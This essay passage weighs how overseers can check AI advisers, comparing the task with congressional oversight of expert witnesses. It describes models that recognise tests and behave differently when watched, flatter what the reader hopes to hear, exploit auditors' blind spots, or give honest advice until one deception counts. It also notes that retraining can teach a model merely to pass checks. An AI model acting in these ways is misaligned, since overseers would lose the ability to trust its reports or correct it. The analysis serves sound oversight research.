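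A more serious difficulty is that some models can recognise a test. OpenAI's report on its GPT-6.2 Astra model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in one, but if it does, its track record shows only how it behaves when it expects to be checked, which is of little use to an overseer.

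### Checks that no legislature had

An overseer can put the same question to many separate copies of an AI adviser and give half of them a different impression of what the overseer wants to hear. Fulbright could not do this when Foster testified about Safeguard. Suppose a committee asks a model 200 times how likely an interceptor is to work, in a new conversation each time, and mentions in half the requests that the reader hopes to buy it. If the average estimate is 60 percent without that remark and 75 percent with it, the model is adjusting its answer toward what the reader hopes to hear. The committee can discover this without knowing the true probability.

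Contradictions of this kind help laypeople. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer after the model had first given the wrong one. In 20, the model simply supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants drew contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Repeated questioning won't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and a model that detects it is being tested might answer consistently only during the test.

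Machine-checked proof protects a nonexpert more completely. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models, and about 45 percent came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on the model's honesty or the length of the argument.

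The checker confirms a statement in a formal language, so the nonexpert still needs someone to make sure that the statement means the same as the claim people care about. The checker also doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. It would accept a logically valid proof that a reactor's two emergency pumps almost never fail together, even if the proof falsely assumed that the pumps fail independently. Proof is therefore a strong check on mathematics and on some properties of software, but it can't show what an enemy will build or whether a radar can recognise a decoy.

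Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model as it works, which no senator could do with a witness. This might reveal that a model recognises a test or is preparing a false answer, even if its answers don't show it. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, December 2026) reported progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its researchers do not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. A layperson would also have to trust whoever built the translation tool.

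### How much carries over

An optimist can argue that AI overseers have far more power than Congress did. They can keep two advisers from communicating, record everything, question an adviser as often as they like and change how it is trained. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that honesty can be the easier way to win a judge's rewards. They told a model to give wrong answers, then trained it with those rewards, and it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

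A check also doesn't need to catch every deception if the same system gives advice many times. Suppose an audit catches one deceptive answer in ten. The chance that a model could give 50 such answers without detection is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent

Congress rarely had this advantage. Foster, for example, described the O'Neill panel to the senators only once. Developers who catch a model can withdraw or retrain every copy of it.

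This calculation holds only if each deception has a separate chance of being caught. If the auditors have a blind spot that the model has learned to exploit, they may miss all 50. The model might also give honest advice until a single deception could do enough damage. Training can make this worse, because a developer who retrains a model every time it fails a check may be teaching it merely to pass the check. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect.

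The sceptic can also point out that experiments on AI debate have not yet produced a substitute for independent experts like Drell. The experiments mostly use questions with known answers and judges that are only somewhat weaker than the debaters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the judges were furthest behind, debate did no better than chance.

The optimist has the better case for work that people can test without trusting the adviser, such as a proof, a program or a battery, but the sceptic has the better case for predictions that nobody can test before acting on them. The claim that a more capable AI system is safe to build is such a prediction, and the AI systems best able to assess it may share the flaws that people are asking about.
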